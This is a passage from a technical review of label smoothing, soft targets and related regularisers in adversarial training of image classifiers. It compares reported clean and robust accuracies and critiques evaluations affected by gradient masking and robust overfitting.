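Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, show how much a better baseline can matter. They kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation data and tested it with a stronger set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, TRADES beat one-hot adversarial training by 1.1 points in their tests, while Jin and colleagues found a gap of 3.7 points under PGD. The networks also differ, so early stopping and stronger attacks may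 not explain the whole difference. But at the training budget, the gains from softening on CIFAR-10 were already smaller than 3.7 points.

Chance could also explain part of the CIFAR-10 result. Gowal and colleagues repeated one-hot adversarial training ten times and report a clean accuracy of 84.85% ± 1.20 and a robust accuracy of 50.80% ± 0.23. Suppose that the ± figure is a standard deviation and that the networks of Jin and colleagues varied as much. The difference between two averages of three networks then has a standard error of about one point. The clean gains of 1.4 and 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 are less than twice that, while those on CIFAR-100 are about three times as large. (Choosing checkpoints by robust accuracy probably adds to the variation in clean accuracy, so this estimate may be too pessimistic.)

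*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) added smoothing to four versions of adversarial training that defend against several kinds of perturbation at once. With early stopping, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by between −0.5 and +0.5 points, and on CIFAR-100 it rose in all four cases, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. The CIFAR-100 change is in the same direction as the earlier result but differs in size. The robust accuracies are much less informative because they come from only 128 test images. Each image accounts for 0.8 points, and the standard error of an accuracy near 45% is over 4 points, which is larger than any change smoothing made under the attack that limits the change to each pixel.

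Adversarial logit pairing, which Harini Kannan and colleagues introduced in 2018, also provides indirect support. It penalises the squared difference between the logits for a clean image and its perturbed version. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, pointed out that shrinking all the logits easily reduces this penalty. When they replaced pairing with a penalty on large logits during adversarial training, they recovered slightly more than half of the robustness gained from pairing, which suggests that lower confidence accounted for much of the benefit. However, they measured this with a ten-step PGD attack, and ten steps can be too few for a model with small logits.

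### Why softer outputs might resist attack

Jin and colleagues explain the gains through the slope of the logits. They start from a theorem of Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues, which says that a change δ to the input cannot alter the prediction if

length of δ ≤ margin / (√2 · L)

The margin is again the true logit's lead over the next highest logit, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the most the logits can change per unit of movement anywhere in the input space. A larger margin and a smaller L both make a classifier more robust.

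L is hard to compute for a deep network, so they used the norm of the Jacobian instead. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel, and its norm is the steepest slope at a given image. They measured this norm at 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images and attacked the images with 20 PGD steps, limiting the total length of the change to each image to 0.5.

| Training | Margin | Jacobian norm | Average ratio | Non-linearity | Accuracy under attack |
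|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.55 | 72.26 | 0.19 | 4.4 | 0.3% |
| Entropy reward only | 1.31 | 3.44 | 2.81 | 52.5 | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, one-hot | 6.12 | 10.69 | 0.64 | 4.6 | 59.1% |
| Adversarial, entropy | 1.12 | 0.84 | 2.99 | 5.4 | 61.4% |

The entropy reward made the Jacobian norm of the adversarially trained network almost thirteen times smaller. A smaller norm is not enough for robustness, because scaling down every logit by the same factor shrinks the margin too. Robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to the norm, which improved because the margin shrank by a factor of only about 5.5. Averaged over images, the ratio rose from 0.64 to 2.99.

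The ratio alone is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. The network with only the entropy reward had a ratio more than four times that of the one-hot adversarially trained network, but it classified only 16.6% of the attacked images correctly, against 59.1%. The slope at an image can be far gentler than the slope a short distance away. Jin and colleagues measured this by comparing the actual change in the logits with the change that the Jacobian predicts. The prediction error was about 52 times as large as the predicted change for the network with only the entropy reward, and about five times as large for the two adversarially trained networks.

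Jin and colleagues conclude that adversarial training keeps the logits close enough to linear for the gentler slope to help. The last two rows fit that account, but the effect was small. Increasing the average ratio almost fivefold added 2.3 points of accuracy. They leave a theoretical explanation of why the combination works to future research.

### Smoothing without adversarial examples

Adversarial training is slow because every update requires several extra passes through the network to build the attack. In 2019, three papers reported that softer labels, alone or with an addition that takes little compute, could provide much of the same protection.

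Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, began with a formula much like the one above. If the logits were linear, the smallest change per pixel that turns the true class into another class would be

(true logit − other logit) / sum over pixels of |difference between the two logits' gradients|

They found that adversarial training reduces both the top and the bottom of this fraction, but reduces the bottom by more. They then asked whether a trainer could get smaller gradients by shrinking the logit gap directly. On MNIST, smoothing alone shrank the gradients, but the logit gap collapsed too, and robustness fell slightly.

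Label smoothing worked only when random Gaussian noise was also added to the training images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with noise and either smoothing or a penalty on large logits had a reported accuracy of about 50% under iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. A suggested explanation is that noise extends the gentler gradients to inputs just outside the ordinary image data, where adversarial examples lie.

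Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR-10 network only on clean images with smoothed labels, and it kept more than 40% accuracy under ten-step PGD without a significant loss in clean accuracy. Lowering the true class's target from 1 to 0.99 was enough to raise accuracy against FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. They called the effect remarkable and could not explain it.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported gains on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with four ways of redistributing the probability taken from the true class. Ordinary smoothing divides it equally among the wrong classes. A second method gives all of it to the class with the lowest predicted probability, and a third gives it to the wrong class with the highest. The fourth spreads it over several classes, giving more to the less likely ones.

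Part of the argument uses a linear classifier for two classes, for which the worst attack can be calculated exactly. Each input has many features, and some separate the classes more widely than others. The most accurate ordinary classifier in this example weights all features equally. The most robust one ignores any feature whose average is so small that the attack can reverse it. Training with the least-likely-class version of smoothing moved weight towards the stronger features and improved robust accuracy. This gain is real because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere and cannot mislead an attacker. The same reasoning does not guarantee a real gain in deep networks, because their slope varies from input to input.

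### Gradient masking

Measured robustness is too high when an attack misses adversarial examples. One cause is gradient masking, where the gradient near an image is tiny or points in a useless direction, so PGD cannot follow it to a nearby error.

Jin and colleagues tested smoothing without adversarial training and found the typical pattern, in which accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps. With a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.1% under ten PGD steps, 23.1% under twenty and 6.3% under forty. The step size limited the ten-step attack, because each step was a tenth of the budget and ten steps reach the edge of the permitted range only if they all go in the same direction. The same attack still reduced the standard network's accuracy to below 0.1%.

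Jin and colleagues found even clearer evidence with a transferred attack, in which they built adversarial examples on a separate standard network and tested the smoothed network on them. The smoothed network classified 46.1% of images correctly under the direct ten-step attack but only 10.2% under the transferred one, even though an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one working from another model. A standard network scored 7.6% on the same transferred images, so smoothing had added very little real protection.

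The smoothed network withstood a gradient attack on 487 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A random search, with up to 10,000 perturbations per image, then found errors on 70 of those 487. The same search found no errors for the adversarially trained networks, with or without the entropy reward.

Smoothing alone helped a little against smaller changes. With a budget of 4, the smoothed network kept 24.6% accuracy under a forty-step attack, while the standard network was again below 0.1%.

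Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, reached the same conclusion with more varied attacks. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images with γ = 0.9, which gives the true class a target of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. They compared it with a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method.

| Attack, budget 8 | Adversarial training | Smoothing alone |
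|---|---|---|
| None | 86.83% | 94.74% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.32% | 64.01% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.24% | 74.83% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 51.14% | 73.15% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 50.34% | 25.02% |
| APGD-CE, 100 steps | 49.35% | 6.86% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 49.13% | 0.15% |
| PGD transferred from a standard network | 85.15% | 8.15% |

MultiTargeted targets a different wrong class on each restart, APGD-CE adjusts its own step size, and ODI chooses starting points that produce varied outputs. Between ten-step PGD and the strongest direct attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by only about three points, while the smoothed network's fell from 64% to almost zero.

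Accuracy under attack rose from 64.0% to 74.8% when the number of steps increased from ten to twenty. This is another warning sign, because a finer search should normally find at least as many errors. Fu and colleagues halved the step size when they doubled the number of steps, so both attacks could travel equally far. They suggest that the larger steps helped the ten-step attack escape from misleading directions close to the image.

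Smoothed targets minimize the loss at a finite logit gap, which may explain how these misleading directions arise. With γ = 0.9, that gap is about 0.75. Fu and colleagues observed logits between about −0.08 and 0.7 in the network trained on smoothed targets, compared with −5 to 15 in the one trained on one-hot labels. If a network gives nearly the same small gap around every training image, PGD has little slope to follow, even though the boundary with another class may still be close. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find the full reason.

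Results for smoothed networks vary widely, even under similar attacks. Twenty-step PGD with the same budget and step size left 74.8% accuracy in this experiment and 23.1% in one by Jin and colleagues, who used a smaller network, a lower γ and five random restarts.

Fu and colleagues still recommend smoothing as a fast, low-level defence because it beats many common attacks without reducing clean accuracy. Their own transferred attack is evidence against this recommendation. An attacker who never sees the smoothed network can reduce its accuracy to about 8% by training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and using that to create the attack.

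These tests refute the claim that smoothing alone makes a deep network robust to changes of the usual size. They don't directly refute Shafahi and colleagues, whose method also needs Gaussian noise, because neither group of critics added noise to its smoothed networks.

Combining softening with adversarial training does much better on the same checks. Transferred attacks were weaker than direct ones, as they should be, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. Jin and colleagues also designed an attack for the softened network that used smoothed labels in its loss and searched for the best γ. With a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, the network kept 45.05% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.21% of TRADES.

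They did not use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020 and that is now a common standard. This leaves some doubt about gains of one or two points. Gowal and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a network trained with MART, a different adversarial method, scored 71.1% under twenty-step PGD and 60.6% under stronger attacks. So a network can mask its gradients to some extent even after adversarial training.

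### Targets above full confidence

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) report a result in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* that seems to contradict the whole case for softening. They trained face-recognition networks with a negative smoothing weight, γ. With three classes and γ = −0.3, for example, the target is (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which is not a probability distribution, and the loss falls without limit as the model becomes more certain. They used γ = −0.05 in their experiments and did not train on adversarial examples.

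The table shows their results for a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 people. The attacks used ten-step PGD with a budget of 8. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model fails to predict the true person, and a targeted one only if the model predicts a particular wrong person.

| Smoothing weight | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack succeeds | Targeted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
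| 0.1 | 97.39% | 100.00% | 92.42% |
| 0 (one-hot) | 94.93% | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| −0.05 | 91.45% | 13.94% | 98.52% |

Struppek and colleagues conclude from the low untargeted figure that negative smoothing makes models more robust. The last column rules this out for the network in the table. A targeted attack that makes the model predict the wrong person also stops it from predicting the right one. Adversarial examples within the budget therefore exist for at least about 98% of the images, and the untargeted attack failed to find most of them.

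A likely explanation is the logit gradient, which equals the output minus the target. An untargeted attack uses the true label as its target. If the model is almost certain of that label, the gradient is almost zero for every class, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. The sign function then also returns zero, and the pixels do not change. A targeted attack uses the wrong person as its target, so the gradient on that person's logit is close to −1, which gives the attack a clear direction.

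All the tests in that experiment were fairly weak. Besides PGD, Struppek and colleagues used a similar iterative method, a single-pixel attack and FGSM. They did not try transferred attacks, a loss based on logits or AutoAttack, any of which could have exposed the problem.

In their experiments, softening the targets with positive smoothing raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points on FaceScrub and by 8.1 on CelebA, another set of faces, while negative smoothing lowered it by about 3.5 points on both. But positive smoothing weakened privacy, the main subject of their work, by making it easier to reconstruct recognisable faces from the trained network. On CelebA, the success rate of such reconstructions rose from 81.8% to 92.9%.

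## Setting the amount of softening example by example

The smoothing methods described so far use one weight for every image. The same attack can leave a ship unmistakable but push a cat that already looked a little like a dog to the edge of the cat class. A single weight then softens the ship's target too much or the cat's too little. The main evidence for choosing the target image by image comes from problems that appear late in adversarial training.

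### Robust overfitting and memorised labels

Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described robust overfitting in 2020. Robust accuracy on test data jumps when the trainer first lowers the learning rate, then declines for the rest of the run, while robust accuracy on the training data keeps rising. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.8% at the best checkpoint to 43.2% at the end, while clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.8%. Since robust overfitting did not reduce clean accuracy, preventing it need not improve accuracy on unperturbed images.

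Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, blame the one-hot labels. Some images naturally lie near the boundary between two classes, and the model should not be confident about their perturbed versions. A one-hot label on such a perturbed image acts much like a wrong label, which a network can fit only by memorising it.

One experiment tested whether networks have the capacity to memorize their training images under adversarial training. It gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing each image. TRADES reached almost 100% training accuracy on both clean and perturbed images. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD failed to fit the random labels, although it reached almost 100% on the true ones.

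Dong and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, so the network can memorise those before it fits the perturbed ones. PGD training uses only perturbed images, which change whenever the weights do. If moving an input by one unit changes the gradient of the clean loss by at most K, then between two nearby settings of the weights, the gradient of the adversarial loss can change by up to 2εK more than that of the clean loss. When Dong and colleagues began training with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial one, the network did fit the random labels.

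This shows that networks can memorise perturbed images, but not that doing so causes the drop in test accuracy. More direct evidence comes from experiments that remove particular images.

### Hard images

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored each training image by how often the network misclassified it during training. When the learning rate dropped on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and fall on the test set. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images hardly changed.

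They prove, for a simple model with two classes and a straight boundary, that an attack increases the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. For an input at distance d on the correct side, the gradient is roughly proportional to the probability of the wrong class, 1/(1 + eᵈ). An attack that moves the input by ε towards the boundary replaces d with d − ε. With ε = 1, this probability rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for an input at distance 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for one at distance 4. The difference between the two inputs' probabilities grows with ε until ε reaches the average of their distances.

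Then they removed images from the training set and trained again. The robust accuracies below are against A³, an adaptive version of AutoAttack, with a budget of 8.

| CIFAR-10 training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Hard images thus helped clean accuracy and hurt robustness. In a longer experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. This lowered clean accuracy from 86.8% to 82.3% but robust accuracy only from 46.1% to 45.7%, so the correct labels had contributed almost nothing to robustness. Removing the images instead raised robust accuracy to 48.8%.

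A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, and one trained without them scored 0%. The 0% is partly expected, because these images had been selected for being misclassified. A second test gives stronger evidence. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.6% clean accuracy, about the same as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. Adversarial training on the easiest gave 61.6% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy.

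Hard images are concentrated in a few classes, so pruning them also changes the balance between classes. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of each class from TRADES training, robust accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.6 when they pruned without balancing the classes. Some of the benefit of pruning may therefore come from the change in class balance.

They also model memorisation mathematically. In the model, ordinary images have a feature that survives the attack. Hard images lack it, but have a "memorisation feature" that looks robust during training and fails on new images. Adversarial training on m ordinary and n hard images weights the two features in the ratio m to n, and by the theorems, robust accuracy falls as n grows. But the proofs require the classifier to have a non-zero constant term. There is no reason for one when the two classes are balanced and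 symmetric, and without it n drops out of the accuracy formulas. The formulas also assume that the attacker leaves the memorisation feature of ordinary images at zero. An attacker who moved it would do more damage as n grew, and the conclusion would then hold. The experiments support the claim better than the theorems do.

### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Removing hard images requires a cutoff, and the best one varied with the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image and soften its label according to its difficulty. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), trains with one-hot labels for 90 epochs and counts each image's errors on its clean version. It rescales the counts to a score s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest. From then on, the target for the true class is

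1 − (1 − q) · s

and the wrong classes share the rest equally. The trainer chooses q, the target for the hardest image. With q = 0.5, an image with a score of 0.4 gets a target of 0.8. With ten classes and q = 0.1, the hardest image gets a uniform target.

As a control, the comparison includes ordinary label smoothing with about the same average softening. On CIFAR-10, the average target for the true class was 0.897 with DPLS and 0.900 with ordinary smoothing. The match was looser on some other datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy against A³, in percent. STL-10 has larger photographs and only 5,000 labelled training images.

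| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 87.19 / 51.80 | 62.88 / 27.36 | 92.96 / 35.20 | 66.95 / 33.12 |
| Hardest tenth removed | 86.44 / 52.56 | 62.28 / 28.05 | 92.68 / 40.87 | 66.75 / 33.15 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 86.96 / 51.99 | 63.02 / 27.67 | 92.65 / 38.44 | 66.90 / 32.05 |
| DPLS | 87.13 / 54.03 | 62.95 / 29.33 | 92.94 / 42.01 | 66.16 / 34.75 |

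DPLS had the highest robust accuracy on all four datasets, beating ordinary smoothing by 1.7 to 3.6 points. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged on three datasets and fell by 0.8 points on STL-10. The SVHN network shows signs of gradient masking, since its accuracy was 76.5% under PGD but only 42.0% under A³. The lower figure is still well above the one-hot network's 35.2%.

These gains are harder to attribute to late training than those of Jin and colleagues, because training stopped ten epochs after the first drop in the learning rate. The smoothing control used an average target of 0.9, which is far milder than the 0.33 that Jin and colleagues used. The table therefore shows that it matters how a small amount of softening is distributed across examples, but a larger fixed amount might work just as well.

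Lee and colleagues also trained with one-hot labels, giving hard images less weight in the loss instead of softening their targets. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points to 53.2%, compared with a 2.2-point gain for DPLS, but it lowered clean accuracy to 86.1%. So most of the robustness gain came from fitting hard images less strongly, and the softer labels mainly protected clean accuracy.

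The strength of the softening also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, q = 0.9 slightly raised both, clean accuracy to 87.7% and robust accuracy to 52.4%. With q = 0.1, robust accuracy was 53.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 85.2%.

The same work does not prove its claim, stated as a theorem, that the best target for each image is proportional to the strength of its robust feature. The proof minimises a linear function of each image's target, which can range from 0.5 to 1 when there are two classes. A linear function has its minimum at one end of the range, so the optimum is full confidence for some images and 0.5 for the others. In this model, an image with a target of 0.5 has no influence on the weights, so the derivation supports pruning those images, and the evidence for proportional smoothing is experimental.

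### Letting the model supply the target

DPLS sets how much probability to take from the true class, but divides it equally among the wrong ones, so an image of a cat that resembles a dog gets the same target probability for "dog" as for "ship". The model's own output gives a better guess at how to divide it. Dong and colleagues had already trained networks towards a running average of the networks' past predictions. Wu and colleagues' method, Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), averages the network's weights instead.

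The averaged network acts as a teacher for the one in training. After each update, the teacher's weights move a small step towards the current weights. ADR then builds the target for an image as follows:

1. The teacher classifies the clean image, and ADR divides its logits by a temperature before applying softmax. A high temperature flattens the output towards uniform. The temperature starts high and falls during training.
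2. ADR sets a mixing weight for the teacher's output, which rises during training as the teacher improves.
3. If the teacher predicts the wrong class, ADR reduces the mixing weight by the difference between that class's probability and the true class's, but never below zero.
4. The target is the teacher's output times the mixing weight, plus the one-hot label times the remainder.

Both the attack and the training loss use this target. At the start, when the teacher's output is almost uniform, the result is close to ordinary label smoothing.

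Step 3 ensures that the true class keeps the highest probability in the softened target. Let g be the teacher's error, the difference subtracted in that step. The mixing weight is then at most 1 − g. The true class has a higher probability than the teacher's top class as long as the mixing weight times (1 + g) is less than 1. That product is at most (1 − g)(1 + g) = 1 − g², which is less than 1 whenever g is positive.

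The same step makes ADR treat some hard images in the opposite way to DPLS. Suppose class 1 is true and the mixing weight starts at 0.9. A teacher output of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) gives a very soft target of (0.505, 0.36, 0.135). A confident error of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) cuts the mixing weight to 0.2 and gives (0.82, 0.16, 0.02). DPLS would soften the label of an image that the network kept getting wrong, while ADR moves the target back towards full confidence in the true class. The two methods agree only in giving ambiguous images soft labels.

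Wu and colleagues report these results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset and target | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-hot | 48.81% | 43.19% | 82.52% | 83.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ADR | 50.38% | 47.18% | 82.41% | 85.08% |
| CIFAR-100, one-hot | 24.95% | 19.66% | 55.81% | 56.58% |
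| CIFAR-100, ADR | 26.87% | 24.23% | 56.10% | 56.95% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, one-hot | 18.06% | 15.86% | 45.87% | 49.35% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ADR | 19.46% | 18.83% | 48.19% | 47.65% |

ADR's advantage in robustness on CIFAR-10 was 4.0 points at the end of training, but 1.6 points between the best checkpoints. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets, so early stopping would have captured more than half of the benefit, but not all. This supports the earlier suspicion that comparisons at the last epoch exaggerate what soft targets add. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint barely changed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and rose by 2.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

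Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with several other methods on CIFAR-10, but not with ADR. Dong and colleagues' method, which averages predictions, reached 85.8% clean and 52.8% robust accuracy, against 86.2% and 54.0% for DPLS on the same schedule. A method that learns from two pretrained teachers, one standard and one robust, and also averages its weights had the highest clean accuracy, 88.3%, with 53.5% robust accuracy. Weight averaging helps even when the labels don't change, so this result doesn't show how much the teachers' targets contributed.

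### Naming the class the attack aimed at

The attack can also determine the target. In 2020, Alfred Laugros, Alice Caplier and Matthieu Ospici proposed Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training (TLAT), which moves an image towards a particular wrong class and gives that class part of the target probability. With a mixing weight of 0.1, an image of a cat moved towards "dog" has a target of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". Dividing the same 0.1 equally among nine wrong classes would give "dog" only about 0.011.

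This target describes how the attack moved the input rather than what the original image resembled, so a picture of a ship gets a share of "dog" if the attack aimed there. The target also weakens the correction slightly. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.6, the gradient on that logit is 0.5 instead of the 0.6 that a one-hot label would produce.

The full method, M-TLAT, adds MixUp to TLAT. Laugros and colleagues report that M-TLAT made image classifiers more robust to nineteen kinds of corruption and five attacks without lowering clean accuracy. MixUp raised clean accuracy in Enomoto's experiments, so M-TLAT's clean accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of TLAT's labels.

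### Features that classes share

Memorisation explains why one-hot labels do harm on hard images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes a cause that applies to easy images too. Cars and trucks both have wheels. Wheels help a network tell a car from a bird, but they also raise the logit for "truck", which a one-hot label for "car" penalises. Early in training, the network still benefits from using wheels. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce the loss further by relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof, which makes it easier to fool.

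They measure this at the last layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. For each class, they average each feature's contribution to that class's logit over perturbed test images of the class, which gives a list of contributions. They compare the lists of every two classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, and add up the positive values. With ten classes, the total cannot exceed 90.

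On CIFAR-10, the total amount of sharing was 16.7 after ten epochs, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. Robust accuracy at those points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. Both rose and then fell, but the final network was more robust than the one at epoch 10 even though it shared less. In a network trained with a teacher's soft labels, the total changed little between the best checkpoint and the end.

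A small mathematical model shows why an attack might discourage shared features. There are three classes. Each has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. All features have an average strength of μ and a standard deviation of σ when present. To classify an input correctly, the model must beat both wrong classes. Its own feature counts equally against both, but a different shared feature counts against each, so the weaker of the two decides the outcome. The average of the weaker of two such features is μ − σ/√π. The attack can take 2ε from either kind of advantage, by lowering one feature and raising another. This leaves

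own feature: μ − 2ε

shared features: μ − σ/√π − 2ε

Training to reduce the worst-case loss gives a feature positive weight only while the expression for that feature is positive, so the shared features drop out first as ε grows. Yet Wei and colleagues prove that increasing the shared features' weight, up to that of the class's own feature, always makes a correct prediction under attack more likely. Their loss is the margin of the best wrong class, which differs from the number of errors.

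They also prove that label smoothing preserves shared features at larger values of ε. This result follows closely from the set-up, because their smoothed loss directly rewards the logits of the wrong classes, which in this model mostly means rewarding shared features.

Wei and colleagues accept that memorisation happens alongside the loss of shared features. If the main problem were that one-hot labels discourage shared features on every image, mildly smoothing every label should help noticeably, but in the matched comparison by Lee and colleagues it added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Concentrating the same softening on hard images worked much better, and so did giving those images less weight while keeping their labels one-hot. These results favour memorisation as the larger cause.

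The shared-features account is more relevant to which wrong classes should receive the probability. DPLS works without distinguishing among the wrong classes, so doing so isn't necessary, but it could help. One could test this by keeping the true class's probability in each ADR target and shuffling the remaining probabilities among the wrong classes. If shared features matter, robustness should fall.

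When Wei and colleagues raised the attack budget from 8 to 12 and then 16, the drop in robust accuracy after the best checkpoint shrank from 5.3 points to 4.6 and then 3.2. They argue that a network that learned fewer shared features has fewer to lose. But the best accuracy also fell with each increase, and the drop stayed between 10% and 12% of it, so the smaller drops are not clear evidence for their explanation.

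### Less certain inputs with unchanged labels

In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) keep the labels one-hot and change the model that generates the adversarial examples. They define adversarial certainty as the variance of a model's logits on its own adversarial examples, averaged over the training images. For each batch, their method, Decreasing Adversarial Certainty (DAC), first updates the weights to reduce this variance, then generates new adversarial examples from the updated model and trains on them with the true labels.

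The results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, end | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 82.68% | 82.88% | 45.71% | 39.66% |
| One-hot with DAC | 83.55% | 84.64% | 48.20% | 42.78% |

Most of DAC's gain in robustness was present at the best checkpoint, which was not true of ADR's gain. DAC raised clean accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, once by only 0.01 points, although they say it did so in every setting. The two exceptions were at the best checkpoint with a larger network, where clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.1% for ordinary adversarial training and from 83.3% to 80.1% for MART.

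The inputs are probably not what matters, because the first update also changes the weights of the model being trained, which lowers its confidence directly. A version that takes less compute drops the two-step procedure and adds the variance of the logits to the training loss as a penalty. Zhang and colleagues found it only slightly worse overall. With ten classes, if the true logit exceeds all the others by t, the variance is 0.09t², so the penalty eventually outweighs the benefit of a larger gap. The best gap is therefore finite, as it is with a softened target, even though the label itself is unchanged. This penalty is close to the one on large logits that Summers and Dinneen used.

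The theorem offered for DAC does not separate these explanations either. Its proof calculates certainty from the model's accuracy under attack, not from its logits, so within the range the theorem covers, less certain examples are those on which the model makes more errors.

### Two meanings of overconfidence

Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training tends to produce overconfident models. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust models are less overconfident than standard ones, judged by their wrong predictions on test images. The claims are compatible because the two groups compared different models on different data.

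Using perturbed training images, Zhang and colleagues compared the last and best checkpoints of adversarial training. Part of their evidence that the last checkpoint was overconfident is that it assigned most of these images to the true class. That result measures accuracy and would not normally count as overconfidence, but the last checkpoint's logits also had higher variance.

The two-class example from the case for full confidence shows how both can be true. In that example, the confidence that minimises the training loss is 1 − r, where r is the share of training images on which the attack succeeds. If r falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as the network memorises its training set, the confidence that minimises the loss rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the network's robust accuracy on test images is only 43%, it is then badly overconfident under attack. A standard network that is almost certain of its answers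 and wrong on nearly every attacked image is even more overconfident.

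## The case for maximum uncertainty on heavily perturbed inputs

The targets considered so far keep the true class as the most probable answer, because the perturbed image still shows the same object. But a photograph of a cat can change so much that nobody could say what it shows, and then no label is correct. Setlur and colleagues developed a method, RCAD (Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions), that makes the model as uncertain as possible about such inputs. They appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. Roughly, the principle is that someone with no reason to prefer any outcome should give every outcome the same probability.

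RCAD is also unusual in aiming for higher clean accuracy rather than robustness. A large network can fit its training labels partly through spurious features, patterns that happen to accompany a class in the training set but have nothing to do with it. For example, if most of the horses in a small dataset stand under a bright sky, the network can use brightness at the top of the picture as evidence for "horse". A large step along the loss gradient exaggerates the patterns that the network uses, including the spurious ones. Training the network to be uncertain about the exaggerated version should make it rely less on those spurious features.

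### One training step

RCAD maximises the average over the training set of

log p(y | x) + λ · H(x′), where x′ = x + α · ∇ₓL

H(x′) is the entropy of the model's output at the moved input, and L is the cross-entropy with the true label at the original one. A training step goes as follows:

1. The model classifies the clean image, which gives the cross-entropy.
2. The trainer differentiates this loss with respect to the pixels and adds α times the gradient to the image. RCAD uses the raw gradient, without the sign function.
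3. The model classifies the moved image, and the trainer computes the entropy of the output.
4. The trainer subtracts λ times the entropy from the clean cross-entropy and updates the weights to reduce the result.

Setlur and colleagues used α = 0.5 and λ = 0.02 on every image benchmark except the smallest, where they used α = 1 and λ = 0.1.

With λ = 0.02, the entropy term is weak. In the earlier three-class example, where the model outputs (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on the moved image, this weight shrinks the entropy term's gradient on the true class's logit from about −0.16 to −0.003. If the model outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image, the clean loss has a gradient of −0.3 on that logit, which is nearly a hundred times as large. But when the model's confidence on the clean image reaches 0.99, the clean gradient is only −0.01. The entropy term therefore matters mostly once the model has almost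 fitted an image, which is also when overfitting is likely.

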